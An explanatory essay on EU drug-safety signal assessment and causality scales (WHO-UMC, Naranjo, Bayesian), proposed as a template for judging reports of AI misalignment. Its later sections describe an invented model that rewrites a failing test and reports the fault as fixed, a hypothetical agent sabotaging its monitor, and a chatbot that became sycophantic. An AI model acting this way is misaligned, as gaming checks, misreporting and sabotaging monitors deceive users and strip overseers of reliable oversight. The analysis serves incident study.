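# Drug safety signal assessment as a template for grading evidence of AI misalignment

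## How a drug side-effect report becomes a validated safety signal

Pharmacovigilance is the monitoring of medicines for harm after they reach the market. Clinical trials enrol too few people, for too short a time, to reveal every side effect, so regulators also collect reports from doctors, pharmacists and patients who suspect that a medicine has hurt someone. Most reports prove little on their own, because people who take medicines also fall ill for other reasons. Regulators in the European Union therefore assess them in stages, each with its own decision-maker and standard of evidence. A suspicion that passes the early stages becomes a validated signal.

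Companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) receive reports of similar standing, often from one user with one transcript, that a model appeared to act against its users' wishes. The procedure for assessing drug reports could serve as a template for grading them.

An invented case illustrates the procedure. A 52-year-old woman in Belgium is in hospital with acute pancreatitis, an inflammation of the pancreas, six weeks after starting a new migraine tablet. Her doctor stops the tablet, and over nine days her pain and blood results improve. The doctor suspects the tablet and reports the case to the national medicines authority.

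### From suspicion to case report

The basic vocabulary comes from the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), through which regulators and drug companies agree on common standards. The European Medicines Agency's *ICH E2D(R1) Guideline on post-approval safety data* (2025) defines an adverse event as any untoward medical occurrence in a patient exposed to a medicine, whether or not the medicine caused it. The event is an adverse reaction if there is at least a reasonable possibility that the medicine caused it. The woman's pancreatitis was an adverse event as soon as it began, and it became a suspected adverse reaction when her doctor suspected the tablet.

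An event that someone reports spontaneously counts as a suspected reaction for regulatory purposes, even when the reporter gives no view on the cause. The label is therefore weak evidence that the drug caused the event, and may reflect only somebody's decision to report. The rule is stricter for reports that a company solicits, for instance through a study. The company submits these only if it or the reporter judges a causal link reasonably possible.

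A case report is valid for submission to a regulator only if it contains four elements:

- at least one adverse event or reaction (or another reportable observation, such as an overdose);
- at least one suspect medicine;
- an identifiable patient;
- an identifiable reporter.

"Identifiable" here means that someone can verify the person exists, even without a name. An age group or a sex is enough for the patient, and the reporter may stay anonymous as long as the recipient knows the reporter exists. A social media username is not enough by itself. A statement that twenty patients had a reaction is also not enough until someone can tie the reaction to a particular patient. If an element is missing, the company has to try to obtain it.

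The Belgian report passes easily. The reaction it describes is also serious, because the woman was admitted to hospital, and unexpected, because the tablet's product information does not mention pancreatitis. A company must normally report a serious, unexpected reaction within 15 calendar days of learning of it. The company or authority that receives the report keeps the reporter's own words and records its evaluation separately, so later readers can tell what the doctor observed from what an assessor inferred.

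Duplicates are the next problem. The woman tells the company about her illness, and a hospital specialist writes to the national authority as well, so one illness has now produced three reports. The European Medicines Agency says duplicates commonly arise when a patient and several professionals report the same event, or when several companies each report the same published case. Staff compare the details of reports to find duplicates, because missed ones make a single patient look like several cases. This is difficult because two people rarely describe an illness in the same way.

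### What counts as a signal

The European Medicines Agency's *Guideline on good pharmacovigilance practices (GVP) Module IX* (2017) is the main source for what follows. It defines a signal as information from one or more sources that suggests a new and possibly causal link between a medicine and an event, or a new aspect of a known link, and that is judged to be "of sufficient likelihood to justify verificatory action". A known reaction can therefore produce a new signal if it proves more frequent or more severe than doctors had believed, or if it occurs in a different group of patients. The definition also covers beneficial events, but regulators consider only adverse ones when monitoring EudraVigilance, the EU database of suspected reactions.

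The definition sets no minimum number of cases or statistical threshold. It requires only a judgement that checking is worthwhile, a much lower bar than concluding that the medicine causes harm. Signals usually concern an active substance, and so every brand that contains it, but some apply only to one strength or formulation and others to a whole class of medicines.

### The stages in order

The central body is the European Medicines Agency's (EMA) Pharmacovigilance Risk Assessment Committee (PRAC). Members called rapporteurs each take the lead on particular medicines or files. The division of tasks depends on whether a medicine has a single EU-wide (central) authorisation or separate national ones. The table combines the definitions in Module IX with the current allocation of tasks in the EMA's *Questions & answers on signal management* (2026).

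| Stage | Who acts | Question | Possible outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | EMA, national authorities, companies | Does a pairing of drug and event deserve a closer look? | Move to validation, or continue routine monitoring |
| Validation | Whoever detected the signal or first learned of it | Is there enough evidence of a possible new link to justify further analysis? | Validated or non-validated signal |
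| Confirmation | PRAC rapporteur for centrally authorised medicines; usually a lead member state for others | Does the PRAC need to analyse the signal? | Confirmed or non-confirmed signal |
| Analysis and prioritisation | PRAC | What is the possible impact, and does the signal need a full assessment? | Assessment with a timetable, transfer to another procedure, or no further action for now |
| Assessment | A rapporteur whom the PRAC appoints, then the full PRAC | Do all the available data point to a new or changed risk? | New or changed risk, refuted signal, or a request for more data |
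| Recommendation | PRAC | What should the company or the regulators do? | Routine monitoring, further study, or regulatory action |

The migraine tablet is centrally authorised, so the European Medicines Agency leads the screening of the EudraVigilance database for it. Depending on the size of the data set, screening means reading case reports, running statistics, or both. The usual statistic is disproportionality, which shows whether an event makes up a larger share of one drug's reports than of other drugs' reports. Module IX recommends screening at least every six months, and more often for most medicines on the agency's list for additional monitoring. Assessors may drop a drug-event pair that has a statistical flag and pursue one that does not.

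Suppose a screen finds eleven reports of pancreatitis with the tablet. Three concern the Belgian woman and two others concern the same man in Spain, so the reports cover eight patients. EMA found the pairing of tablet and pancreatitis, so EMA also validates it.

### Validation under three headings

Validation is a check of the documents behind a signal, which must contain evidence "demonstrating the existence of a new potentially causal association". The evidence only has to show that the association could be causal. Module IX groups the relevant considerations under three headings.

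**Previous awareness.** Assessors first check whether the reaction already appears in the product information for the tablet or for another medicine with the same substance. They also look for earlier evaluations, for example in the original application for authorisation or in the safety reports that companies submit periodically. If the tablet's leaflet had already listed pancreatitis, the eight cases would have added nothing new unless they showed a change, such as a first death.

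The longest part of the checklist covers the **strength of the evidence**. It starts with the number of cases after removing duplicates, and how many of those are *supportive*. A case is supportive if, for example, the timing fits, the illness subsided when the patient stopped the drug or came back when the patient resumed it, and no other cause is apparent. Of the eight patients in the invented cluster, one has gallstones, a common cause of pancreatitis, and two have reports that contain little beyond the diagnosis, which leaves five supportive cases. Assessors can use formal scales to judge how likely it is that the drug caused the event in a single case, but validation does not depend on them.

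Assessors then compare the number of cases with exposure, meaning how many people took the tablet and for how long. Five cases would be alarming among two thousand patients but might be fewer than chance alone would produce among two million. Assessors also search under related medical terms, since one doctor may write "pancreatitis" where another records only a raised pancreatic enzyme. They consider how consistent the cases are, how well they are documented, whether the reaction is related to dose, whether there is a plausible biological mechanism, and, where it applies, disproportionality.

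**Clinical relevance and context.** The assessors consider how serious and how severe the reaction is, whether patients recover, and whether the cases involve other medicines, vulnerable groups such as children or pregnant women, or unusual patterns of use such as overdose. Pancreatitis can be fatal, so the cluster scores high on relevance. This score doesn't show whether the drug caused the reaction, because even a life-threatening event may be a coincidence.

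The checklist has no weights, total score or pass mark, so two competent assessors could reach different verdicts on the same eight patients. The European Medicines Agency allows for this by letting organisations divide the work differently between validation and later assessment. It does require every organisation to keep an audit trail of its analyses and decisions, with dates and reasons.

The record matters most when a signal is not validated. If the screen had found only the Belgian woman, EMA might reasonably have declined to validate the signal. A non-validated signal is defined as one whose documentation "at that point in time" does not contain sufficient evidence. If seven more patients appeared a year later, an assessor could reopen the question and check the audit trail for the basis of the earlier decision.

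### From confirmation to a recommendation

The European Medicines Agency (EMA) validates the signal based on the five supportive cases and enters it in the EU's tracking system. The PRAC rapporteur for the tablet then has 30 days to decide whether to confirm it. Confirmation means that the signal merits discussion at EU level and further investigation by the committee. EMA states that it does not imply an established causal relationship, although "confirmed" can sound like "proven".

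A rapporteur may decline to confirm a validated signal for reasons unrelated to its truth, such as when another procedure is already dealing with it or the product information of other medicines with the same substance already covers the reaction. The rapporteur may also decline because the evidence is weak, or because the signal was reviewed earlier and the new data add nothing substantial. This decision too applies only "at that point in time", and the rapporteur has to give reasons for it. Where a signal involves several rapporteurs or lead member states, confirmation by one of them is enough to send it to the PRAC.

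At its next meeting, the PRAC initially analyses how the signal might affect patients and the medicine's balance of benefit and risk. This analysis determines how urgently the work proceeds. A company that believes a problem needs faster action can notify regulators through a quicker channel. The committee can also widen the assessment, for example to other medicines in the same class. Alternatively, it can close the signal procedure and move the matter to another one, such as the company's next periodic safety report. For the migraine tablet, the committee decides on a full assessment and appoints a rapporteur to lead it.

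For the assessment, the company submits a cumulative review of its evidence from spontaneous reports, clinical trials and the scientific literature. The rapporteur may add laboratory findings, data from healthcare databases or information from regulators elsewhere. According to the European Medicines Agency, the company usually has two months to respond and the PRAC has a further 60 days to assess the response, with shorter or longer periods where appropriate. Including the 30 days for confirmation, the process takes about five months after validation, not counting delays from meeting dates or a second round of questions.

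Suppose pancreatitis is as common in the company's trials among patients on a placebo as among patients on the tablet, and the five supportive cases turn out to fit the normal rate of the illness. The PRAC would probably regard the signal as refuted. Module IX defines a refuted signal as a validated signal that further assessment has shown to be "false", meaning that a causal association cannot be established at that point in time. This is weaker than proof that no link exists, because the PRAC could reach the same verdict about a drug that does cause pancreatitis in one in ten thousand patients if the trials were too small to reveal a risk of that size.

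If the trials instead show an excess of pancreatitis on the tablet, the PRAC will probably recommend a change to the product information. The European Medicines Agency (EMA) lists many other possible recommendations, including a new safety study, a letter to health professionals, an inspection, a formal EU-level review of the medicine, and no action beyond routine monitoring "at this point of time". The PRAC adopts a recommendation each time it discusses a signal, so the first may be only a request for data. If the medicine is centrally authorised, a recommendation for regulatory action then goes to EMA's main committee on human medicines for endorsement.

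Under Module IX, regulators should consider protective measures at any stage of this process, even before a formal assessment is complete, if the information suggests a risk that needs timely prevention. A regulator can therefore warn doctors about pancreatitis while still unsure whether the tablet causes it.

According to the European Medicines Agency's *Meeting highlights from the Pharmacovigilance Risk Assessment Committee (PRAC)* (2026), the committee began reviewing a safety signal on human normal immunoglobulin medicines, which contain antibodies from donated blood, at its meeting of 26 to 29 October 2026. Starting a review does not establish that the medicines cause the suspected side effect.

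### The rules in force

The European Medicines Agency (EMA) adopted the current version of Module IX, Revision 1, on 9 October 2017, and it took effect on 22 November that year. Part of it is out of date because Commission Implementing Regulation 2025/1466 amended the legislation it is based on. The provisions on companies' monitoring of EudraVigilance entered into force on 12 August 2025. According to EMA, companies must still monitor the database, but as an additional source that supports their other signal work. The pilot scheme in which they searched it for signals and sent regulators standalone notifications has ended. The sequence of stages remains the same.

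The European Medicines Agency's *PRAC workplan 2026* (2026) includes a second revision of Module IX to match the amended legislation. The revision had not appeared by 27 August 2026, when the agency's *Good pharmacovigilance practices (GVP)* page still described the updates as upcoming and listed no document under public consultation. Under the agency's *EU implementation strategy of ICH E2D(R1) Guideline* (2026), newer definitions for case reports took effect on 18 March 2026, with a transition period for companies until 18 September. The Brussels Times reported in *New EU legislation aims to boost critical medicine supply and cut costs* that the European Parliament gave final approval to a broader reform of EU medicines law in November 2026, though the measures it describes concern matters such as shortages and generic medicines.

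Other agencies use different terms. The US Food and Drug Administration mainly refers to adverse events and publishes lists of "potential signals". The World Health Organization's traditional definition of a signal refers to a possible causal relationship that was previously unknown or incompletely documented.

### Reports about AI models

A deployed model is an AI model that the public, business customers or the developer's own staff are using. Many are large language models, which learn to produce text from large amounts of existing text. When a developer connects such a model to suitable tools, it can also run programs, edit files and send messages.

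Misalignment means that a model pursues aims or takes actions contrary to what its developer or user intends. Failures caused by a lack of skill, such as breaking a program because the model cannot write the correct code, do not count. A model may be misaligned if it can write the correct code but instead disables the check that would have exposed the fault. A misalignment report is an account of a deployed model appearing to act in a misaligned way, usually with a transcript or log attached.

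In a second invented case, a software firm asks a model to repair a program that fails an automatic test. The model rewrites the test so that the faulty program passes, and its final message describes the fault as repaired. An engineer discovers this two days later and sends the transcript to the model's developer.

The altered test corresponds to the adverse event, and misalignment is the suspected cause. Other causes could have produced the same transcript. The engineer may have told the model only to "get the tests passing", or the model may have misread the code and thought the test was wrong. The comparison is imperfect because the doctor was unsure whether the tablet contributed to the illness. A good log can show that the model changed the test, so only the reason is in doubt.

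Still, the developer's first questions resemble those of a drug assessor, and the three validation headings are easy to adapt. The developer can check whether its own testing had already revealed this behaviour. It can remove copies of the same transcript, count the separate incidents that remain, and compare that number with how much people use the model for such work. It can also consider what harm would follow if the behaviour recurred where nobody checked the result.

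The report may also affect a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. If the safety case for this model relies on the claim that it does not tamper with checks on its own work, a single credible report of tampering puts that claim in question, much as a newly found side effect can change the balance of benefit and risk behind a medicine's authorisation.

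A developer that has only one reported transcript and has not run any experiments must decide whether to close the report, keep it to compare with later ones, or assign people to investigate. Treating every such report as proof would lead the developer to restrict its models over misunderstandings and faked transcripts, while waiting for proof would leave a misaligned model in use in the meantime.

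## Judging a single drug case with the WHO-UMC and Naranjo scales

Causality assessment is a judgement of how likely it is that a drug caused the event in a particular case. Many assessors use either the WHO-UMC system, which sorts cases into six categories, or the Naranjo scale, which adds up points from ten questions. Both use the same few kinds of evidence in the patient's history.

### What one case can show

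Assessors start with timing, because a drug cannot have caused an event that began before the first dose. The interval after the first dose should also fit the suspected mechanism. Throat swelling minutes after an injection fits an allergic reaction well. The Belgian woman developed pancreatitis six weeks after starting her migraine tablet, and that interval is weak evidence either way.

Dechallenge means stopping the drug to see whether the event subsides. How strongly an improvement suggests that the drug was the cause depends on the usual course of the illness. Acute pancreatitis often settles within days or weeks of hospital care, so the woman might have recovered in nine days even if the tablet had not caused it. Improvement would be stronger evidence if a rash had lasted for months and then faded two days after the last dose.

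Rechallenge means giving the drug again to see whether the event returns. A return is usually the strongest evidence a single patient can provide, because a coincidence would have to happen twice. Doctors rarely do this on purpose, since it could make the patient dangerously ill again (a developer can rerun an AI model without this risk). It sometimes happens by accident, for instance when a patient finds the old packet and resumes the tablets.

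Assessors also check whether the event grew worse at a higher dose or milder at a lower one. They look for other causes, such as gallstones or a second medicine, and ask whether the drug's known pharmacology could produce the event. Even when a case is strong on all these points, assessors cannot observe what would have happened to the same patient over the same weeks without the drug.

### The six WHO-UMC categories

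The World Health Organization (WHO) runs its international drug monitoring programme with the Uppsala Monitoring Centre (UMC) in Sweden. WHO-UMC developed the categories in consultation with the national centres in that programme.

| Category | Timing | Other causes | After stopping the drug | Further condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certain | Plausible | Disease or other drugs cannot explain the event | Response is pharmacologically or pathologically plausible | The event is an objective and specific disorder or a recognised drug effect; satisfactory rechallenge if necessary |
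| Probable | Reasonable | Unlikely to explain the event | Response is clinically reasonable | None; rechallenge not required |
| Possible | Reasonable | Could also explain the event | Information may be missing or unclear | None |
| Unlikely | Makes a link improbable but not impossible | Provide plausible explanations | No criterion | None |
| Conditional | No criterion | No criterion | No criterion | Assessors need more data, or are already examining them |
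| Unassessable | No criterion | No criterion | No criterion | Information is insufficient or contradictory, and nobody can supplement or verify it |

The boundary between "certain" and "probable" depends on whether the timing is "plausible" or only "reasonable". According to WHO-UMC, timing is plausible if the details give a positive argument for the drug as the cause, and reasonable if it is not unreasonable. Few reports are strong enough to count as "certain".

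Most cases are "possible" or "probable", so assessors usually start with one of those two and check its criteria against the report. They move up a category if the evidence seems stronger and down if it seems weaker. The Belgian woman's case is probable if her doctors looked carefully for other causes and found none, but only possible if a scan showed gallstones.

Assessors could reasonably disagree about whether her case could ever be rated "certain". That rating requires a sufficiently specific event, even after a positive rechallenge. WHO-UMC's examples of events that qualify are anaphylaxis (a severe allergic reaction) immediately after a drug the patient had received before, and "grey baby syndrome" after the antibiotic chloramphenicol. Doctors can establish pancreatitis objectively, but it has many causes, so it may not be specific enough.

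### The Naranjo scale and a worked score

*A method for estimating the probability of adverse drug reactions* (Naranjo, Busto and colleagues, 1981) splits the overall judgement into ten questions. The table lists them in slightly simplified wording, with the points for each answer. "Do not know" always scores 0 and also covers questions that do not apply. The last column shows the scores for the Belgian case.

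| Question | Yes | No | Belgian case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Are there previous conclusive reports of this reaction? | +1 | 0 | +1 |
| 2. Did the event appear after the patient received the drug? | +2 | −1 | +2 |
| 3. Did it improve after the patient stopped the drug or received a specific antagonist? | +1 | 0 | +1 |
| 4. Did it reappear when the patient took the drug again? | +2 | −1 | 0 |
| 5. Could other causes on their own have produced it? | −1 | +2 | +2 |
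| 6. Did it reappear when the patient received a placebo? | −1 | +1 | 0 |
| 7. Did tests find the drug in blood or other fluids at toxic concentrations? | +1 | 0 | 0 |
| 8. Was it more severe at a higher dose, or less severe at a lower one? | +1 | 0 | 0 |
| 9. Had the patient reacted similarly to the same or similar drugs before? | +1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10. Did objective evidence confirm the event? | +1 | 0 | 0 |
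| **Total** | | | **6** |

Totals on the Naranjo scale run from −4 to +13. A total of 9 or more is "definite", 5 to 8 is "probable", 1 to 4 is "possible", and 0 or less is "doubtful".

LiverTox, a US government reference work on liver injury from medicines, gives detailed instructions for each answer. A "yes" to question 1 requires at least two detailed published reports or an entry in a reliable source such as a textbook. The tablet's product information does not mention pancreatitis, so suppose that two medical journals have each described a case in detail, which gives the woman her first point (+1). Her illness began after she started the tablet (+2) and improved after she stopped it (+1).

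The "no" to question 5 is worth 2 points, but only after a systematic and complete search for other causes. Suppose her doctors have ruled out gallstones, heavy drinking, other medicines and the other common causes. She has not taken the tablet again, and her doctor reported that her blood results improved but attached no laboratory documents. The assessor therefore gives 0 for questions 4 and 10 for now. Questions 6 to 9 also score 0, and the total is 6, which the scale classes as probable.

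If she resumes the tablet at home by mistake and the pancreatitis returns, the positive rechallenge adds 2 points and brings the total to 8, which is still probable. If the hospital then sends laboratory results showing raised pancreatic enzymes, the case gains a ninth point and becomes definite. Without the rechallenge, the same results would bring the total to only 7.

The search for other causes matters as much as the rechallenge. If a scan had shown gallstones, the original total of 6 would have fallen to 3. If nobody had looked for other causes, it would have been 4. Both totals fall in the "possible" category, so the rating depends on how thoroughly the hospital investigated.

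Prior knowledge can also count twice. LiverTox allows assessors to answer "yes" to question 4 without a rechallenge if the causal link is well known and a rechallenge would be unethical or clinically impossible. A familiar reaction can then get three points from earlier patients' experience, while a new reaction gets none. The WHO-UMC system gives prior knowledge a smaller role because it is meant particularly for finding unknown reactions.

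### Agreement between raters

Researchers usually test these scales by giving the same cases to several raters. Raters sometimes agree by luck, so researchers report kappa, which corrects for chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If two raters agree on 80% of cases and would agree on 50% by chance, kappa is (0.80 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.60. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

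Naranjo and colleagues gave 63 published cases to two physicians and four pharmacists. The raters first used conventional definitions of definite, probable, possible and doubtful, and pairs of raters agreed on 41% to 57% of cases (kappa 0.21 to 0.37). Six weeks later they scored the same cases, in a new order, with the ten questions. Agreement rose to between 83% and 92% (kappa 0.69 to 0.86). Correlations between raters' scores remained high when they repeated the exercise four months later.

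These results may make the scale look better than it is. Journal cases tend to be better documented than ordinary reports, and every rater used the old definitions first, so practice may explain part of the gain. The team also acknowledges that agreement doesn't establish accuracy, because raters can agree and all be wrong. It had no independent way to know which reactions the drugs had caused, so it compared the raters with a consensus of three experts, all among the paper's authors.

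Later results for the Naranjo scale were less impressive. *Interrater agreement of two adverse drug reaction causality assessment methods* (Mouton, Mehta and colleagues, 2017) cites two studies in which raters agreed about equally well with the Naranjo scale and with overall judgement. One of these studies compared the Naranjo scale with the WHO-UMC system. LiverTox summarises a Spanish study of 225 suspected liver injuries in which two reviewers using the Naranjo scale agreed on only 45% of cases (kappa 0.17). They agreed on 72% (kappa 0.71) when they used a scale designed for liver injury.

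Gallagher, Kirkham and colleagues in Liverpool turned the Naranjo questions into a flowchart. In *Development and Inter-Rater Reliability of the Liverpool Adverse Drug Reaction Causality Assessment Tool* (2011), seven investigators applied it to 37 published cases. The overall kappa was 0.43, and kappas for pairs of raters ranged from 0.31 to 0.96.

Mouton and colleagues compared the flowchart with the WHO-UMC system on 48 patients at South African hospitals. They randomly assigned four experienced raters so that two judged each case with WHO-UMC and two with the flowchart. Agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.61 for WHO-UMC (95% confidence interval 0.43 to 0.80) and 0.27 for the flowchart (0.07 to 0.46). The sample was small, and the raters already knew how to make overall judgements but had only brief training on the flowchart. Still, a more detailed procedure evidently does not guarantee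 better agreement.

The choice of method can also change the verdict. In three of the South African cases, including one of low blood sugar in a patient on insulin, both WHO-UMC raters chose the top category but both flowchart raters chose "probable". In *Imputation of adverse drug reactions* (2017), Varallo, Planeta and colleagues had four judges apply ten algorithms to 44 hospital cases. The algorithms used different terms, which the researchers first had to translate into four common categories.

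Raters disagree most where a question requires clinical judgement. Naranjo and colleagues traced most disagreement to question 5, on other possible causes of the event, where pharmacists were more likely than physicians to answer "do not know". The South African pharmacists and clinicians also disagreed about whether an underlying disease could explain the event. This disagreement is a serious weakness because the answer to question 5 can change the total score by three points.

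### Language models as assessors

The US Food and Drug Administration's adverse event database received more than two million reports in 2025, up from 781,619 in 2011. That growth has led researchers to test whether large language models can apply the Naranjo scale. Three studies from 2026 all involve the same department at the University of Copenhagen, so they do not independently confirm one another.

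*Biomedical Large Language Models and Prompt Engineering for Causality Assessment* (Heckmann, Papoutsi and colleagues, 2026) compared three small models trained on medical text with a pharmacist and a physician on 150 reports. The best combination of model and instructions matched the experts' final Naranjo category in 63.3% of reports but their exact score in only 24%. Most reports fell into "possible", so a model could often match the experts' category without weighing the evidence well. When information was missing, the experts often answered "unknown", whereas the models tended to give a confident answer.

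The same study reports 23.3% for one of the models with the "WHO-UMC algorithm". However, the method it describes under that name is a four-step procedure for vaccine reactions, so the figure is weak evidence about the six categories above. The two experts agreed on every question in all 150 reports, which is hard to reconcile with the earlier rater studies and raises doubts about how independently the experts worked.

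*Optimizing Large Language Models for Causality Assessment in Pharmacovigilance* (Heckmann, Vermillet and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger test, which compared OpenAI's GPT-5.2 with the consensus of three pharmacy students and a physician on 723 reports. The model chose the same category as the humans in 45.0% of cases, and the correlation between their total scores was only 0.08. The humans scored the question about timing 0 in 99% of cases because the reports lacked treatment dates, while the model often inferred the order of events from context and scored it 2.

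The researchers then adjusted the model's temperature, which controls how random its output is. Agreement on the category rose to 72.0% when they selected a temperature for each case. But they made each selection by comparing the model's answers with the experts' scores and reasoning, which is possible only if someone has already assessed the case. No single temperature worked better across all cases, so the 72.0% does not show how the model would perform on a new report.

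Lopez, Boccia and Sessa (2026), in *Multi-Agent Retrieval-Augmented Causality Assessment (MARCA) of Individual Case Safety Reports in Pharmacovigilance*, divided causality assessment among four language-model agents. One searched the medical literature, another checked drug labels, a third looked for objective evidence, and the fourth weighed the case as a whole. On 1,562 drug-event pairs from 215 reports, the final category matched the expert reference in 79.4% of pairs, with a kappa of 0.587.

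A junior human assessor read the agents' reasoning and assigned the points, so the result was not fully automated. A junior assessor, apparently the same one, also wrote the first draft of the expert reference, which may have raised agreement. On the hardest question, about other causes, raw agreement was 85.4% but kappa was only 0.269, so much of the agreement could have arisen by chance.

### Missing answers and unequal evidence

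The Naranjo scale handles missing information badly. If an assessor answers "do not know" to every question, the total is 0 and the case is "doubtful", a category that supposedly means something other than the drug was the likely cause. If the assessor knows only that the event followed the drug and that earlier reports exist, the total is 3, or "possible". Reports with little information therefore score low even when the drug was responsible. The experts in the GPT-5.2 study gave an average total of 2.51. WHO-UMC's "conditional" and "unassessable" categories at least distinguish missing information from evidence against the drug.

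Several Naranjo questions rarely apply to reports from ordinary practice. Few patients receive a placebo after a suspected reaction, and few reports include drug concentrations or results at different doses. In the GPT-5.2 study, the experts and the model both scored all 723 cases 0 on questions 7, 8 and 9. Their perfect agreement on those questions doesn't measure skill at assessing causes. If only questions 1, 2, 3, 5 and 10 have usable answers, the highest possible total is 7, which is too low for "definite".

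The Naranjo scale also gives the same points to evidence of different strength. Any onset after the drug scores 2 points, whether the interval is six minutes or six weeks. Improvement scores 1 point, whether the illness normally lasts a week or a lifetime. LiverTox makes a similar criticism for liver injury, where the exact time to onset and time to recovery are among the most important clues.

A Naranjo total of 6 therefore does not correspond to a particular probability, let alone twice the probability of a total of 3. According to WHO-UMC, no assessment system has been shown to give a precise and reliable estimate of how likely it is that a drug caused an event. Formal assessment can reduce disagreement and classify cases, but it cannot prove causation.

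Researchers can still check how scores relate to later judgements. Murayama, Sakuma and colleagues (2018), in *Improving the assessment of adverse drug reactions using the Naranjo Algorithm*, studied 1,579 suspected reactions among Japanese hospital inpatients. Physician reviewers accepted 997 (63%) as real reactions, but 94% of those scoring 5 or more, so a score in that range was informative in that setting. The 94% figure may not hold for reports where fewer of the suspicions are correct, and the reference standard was again physicians' opinion.

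### The Bayesian alternative

Bayesian assessment expresses the judgement as a probability. The assessor starts with the odds that the drug caused the event before considering the details of the case. Each piece of evidence then multiplies those odds by a likelihood ratio:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio 1 × likelihood ratio 2 × …

A likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the drug caused the event, divided by the probability of the same evidence if something else caused it. Assessors have to calculate each ratio given the evidence already included, or they will count the same information twice.

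The following figures for the Belgian case are invented. Among 100,000 people who take the migraine tablet for two months, four would develop pancreatitis anyway and the tablet causes one further case. The prior odds that the tablet caused a given case are therefore 1 to 4, a probability of 20%. A thorough search finds no other cause in 80% of the cases due to the tablet and 20% of the rest, so finding none multiplies the odds by 4, to 1 to 1, a probability of 50%. Patients improve within nine days of stopping the tablet in 90% of the cases it caused and 75% of the others, so improvement multiplies the odds by 1.2 and raises the probability only to 55%.

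Suppose the illness returns on rechallenge in 60% of the cases caused by the tablet and 5% of the others. The ratio is 12, so a recurrence multiplies the odds that the tablet caused the illness by 12, bringing them to 14.4 to 1, or a probability of about 94%. The Naranjo scale gives recurrence on rechallenge twice as many points as improvement after stopping, but in this example it counts nearly fourteen times as much. This comparison uses the logarithms of the ratios because they add up as points do.

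The starting odds also affect the probability. If forty of the patients would have developed pancreatitis anyway, the probability before rechallenge would be 11% instead of 55%, but the Naranjo total would still be 6.

Assessors seldom have such figures, which is the main practical obstacle. To set the prior odds, they need to know how often the drug causes the event, and they don't know this for a new reaction. They can estimate the missing numbers, but the result will then look more precise than it is. WHO-UMC and Naranjo need only the case report and general medical knowledge, and both are still often used.

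A regional drug-monitoring centre in Porto, Portugal, has used a partly automated method since 2018. Algarvio, Conceição and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence in pharmacovigilance*, describe it as a Bayesian network, a diagram of linked variables with probabilities for how each depends on others. It uses more than 12 years of the centre's reports and expert assessments, and has cut assessment time from days to hours.

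In one case, a 50-year-old man developed hives on the day he took the antibiotic ciprofloxacin and recovered after stopping it and receiving treatment. The network's result of 83.15% for "probable" is the estimated chance that the centre's expert would choose that category, not the chance that ciprofloxacin caused the hives.

The expert agreed with 87.3% of the network's "probable" results and 71.4% of its "definitive" ones. Algarvio and colleagues also write that its errors always fell one level below the expert's verdict, but a wrong "definitive" must be too high because that is the top category. The centre has not updated the network since 2018, and staff need training to use it. The network does without the missing figures by predicting the expert's opinion, so it may also repeat any consistent mistakes the expert made.

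## Judging a single misalignment report

The main question about a drug report is whether the drug caused the event, but for an authentic log of a model's actions it is usually why the model took them.

People arguing about such an incident are often addressing different questions, so it helps to separate three and answer them in order. Is the record authentic? Did the behaviour come from the model, or from the prompt, the tools or the user? If it came from the model, was it misalignment or a mistake?

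### Is the record authentic?

Many reports reach the public as transcripts on social media. In *Scheming in the wild*, Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) searched X for these transcripts and worked with two kinds, share links and screenshots. A share link opens a copy of a conversation on the AI company's own website. The copy usually covers a long exchange, and the team considers it impossible to fake. A screenshot is easier to forge or crop, but the person who posts it often explains what went wrong. It may also be the only public record of what happened with an agent, meaning a model connected to tools so that it can carry out tasks by itself.

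A share link still proves only that the exchange took place. The user may have asked the model to play a rogue machine forty messages earlier, so the assessor has to read the conversation from the beginning. Saved preferences that shaped the replies may not appear in the link. Developers can check more than outsiders because they may hold their own copy of the exchange. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) gives the example of OpenAI, which can find the matching logs if a user includes a conversation ID when reporting a problem.

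Sometimes it is unclear whether a model was involved at all. Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, opened in early 2026. According to *From Agent-Only Social Networks to Autonomous Scientific Research* (2026), security researchers found only about 17,000 human owners behind its agents, or 88 agents per owner. One agent could register hundreds of thousands of accounts because the site set no limit. 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article* describes "a huge amount of clearly human activity" on the site by people pretending to be AI. An account's claim to be an agent is therefore weak evidence that a model wrote its posts.

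### Model, prompt, tools or user

Ezell and colleagues borrow from accident investigation in fields such as aviation, where analysts trace a chain of causes rather than a single one. Their framework has three groups of causes. System factors stay the same from one use to the next and include the training data, the learning methods, the system prompt (standing instructions that the model receives before any user's message) and the scaffolding (software that connects the model to its tools). Contextual factors are specific to the task and cover how the user worded it, which tools the agent had, and what it read while working. Cognitive errors, a term that does not imply a human-like mind, are visible faults in how the agent observed, understood, decided or acted.

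These groups don't quite fit the assessor's question. The system prompt and scaffolding count as system factors, but both are outside the model, and a business customer may have written them.

Two incidents from 2025 illustrate this distinction. In May, xAI's chatbot Grok brought up an alleged "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. xAI traced this to a change in the system prompt, which directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. In April, GPT-4o became excessively flattering after OpenAI updated the model itself, although the company could say only that several training changes may have combined to cause the problem.

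Both the model and its context probably contribute to most incidents. A model might tamper with tests only when its instructions mention a deadline, much as some drugs harm only patients with a particular genetic variant. The assessor therefore needs to check whether another model would have done the same in that context, and whether this model would have done it in a slightly different one.

### Misalignment or mistake

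*Why did my model do that?*, a post on the AI safety research website Alignment Forum, describes a hypothetical coding agent that puts a bug in the program monitoring it. The bug looks like sabotage, but it could also have come from confusion or a mistake. The remedy depends on the cause. A developer can rewrite an instruction that confused the agent, but may have to take the model out of service if it sabotaged its monitor.

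*Model Incrimination*, a 2026 conference paper, also argues that behaviour alone cannot establish misalignment. Its researchers built six test environments in which models do alarming things, for investigators to practise on. Their protocol starts with a list of possible explanations. *How do environmental factors impact AI behaviour?*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), lists among the criticisms of earlier safety tests that alarming behaviour is often compatible with a benign explanation.

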